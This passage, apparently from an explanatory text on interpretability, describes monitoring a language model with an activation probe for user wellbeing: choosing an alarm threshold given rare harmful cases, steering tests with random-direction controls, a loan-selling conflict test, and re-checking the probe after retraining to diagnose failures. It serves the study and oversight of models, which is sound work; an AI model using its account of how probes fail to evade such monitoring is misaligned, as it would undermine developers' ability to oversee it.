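Setting the probe's threshold also requires realistic conversations, because serious cases are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations involve a user doing something harmful, and the probe catches 80% of these while flagging 5% of the rest. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% would be correct. That rate might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a gentle question, but not if an alarm ends the conversation.

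The causal test uses the same messages. Adding the "bad for the user" direction to the model's activations on a harmless message should make the model more likely to warn the user, and subtracting it on a harmful message should remove the warning. Random directions of the same length should have neither effect, and steering should not change answers to neutral questions. To learn how much weight the model gives to wellbeing, the developer can add a competing aim, such as an instruction to sell a loan, and measure how bad the loan must be before the model advises against it.

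After each retraining, the developer should run the frozen probe on the same test messages and on some new ones, reset the threshold, and repeat the causal test. If the frozen probe fails but a newly trained one works, the model probably still represents wellbeing, but in a different direction. If both fail, the model may have lost the information or may no longer represent it linearly. If both work but the model has stopped warning users, the developer has to look at how the model uses the information rather than try to improve the probe.
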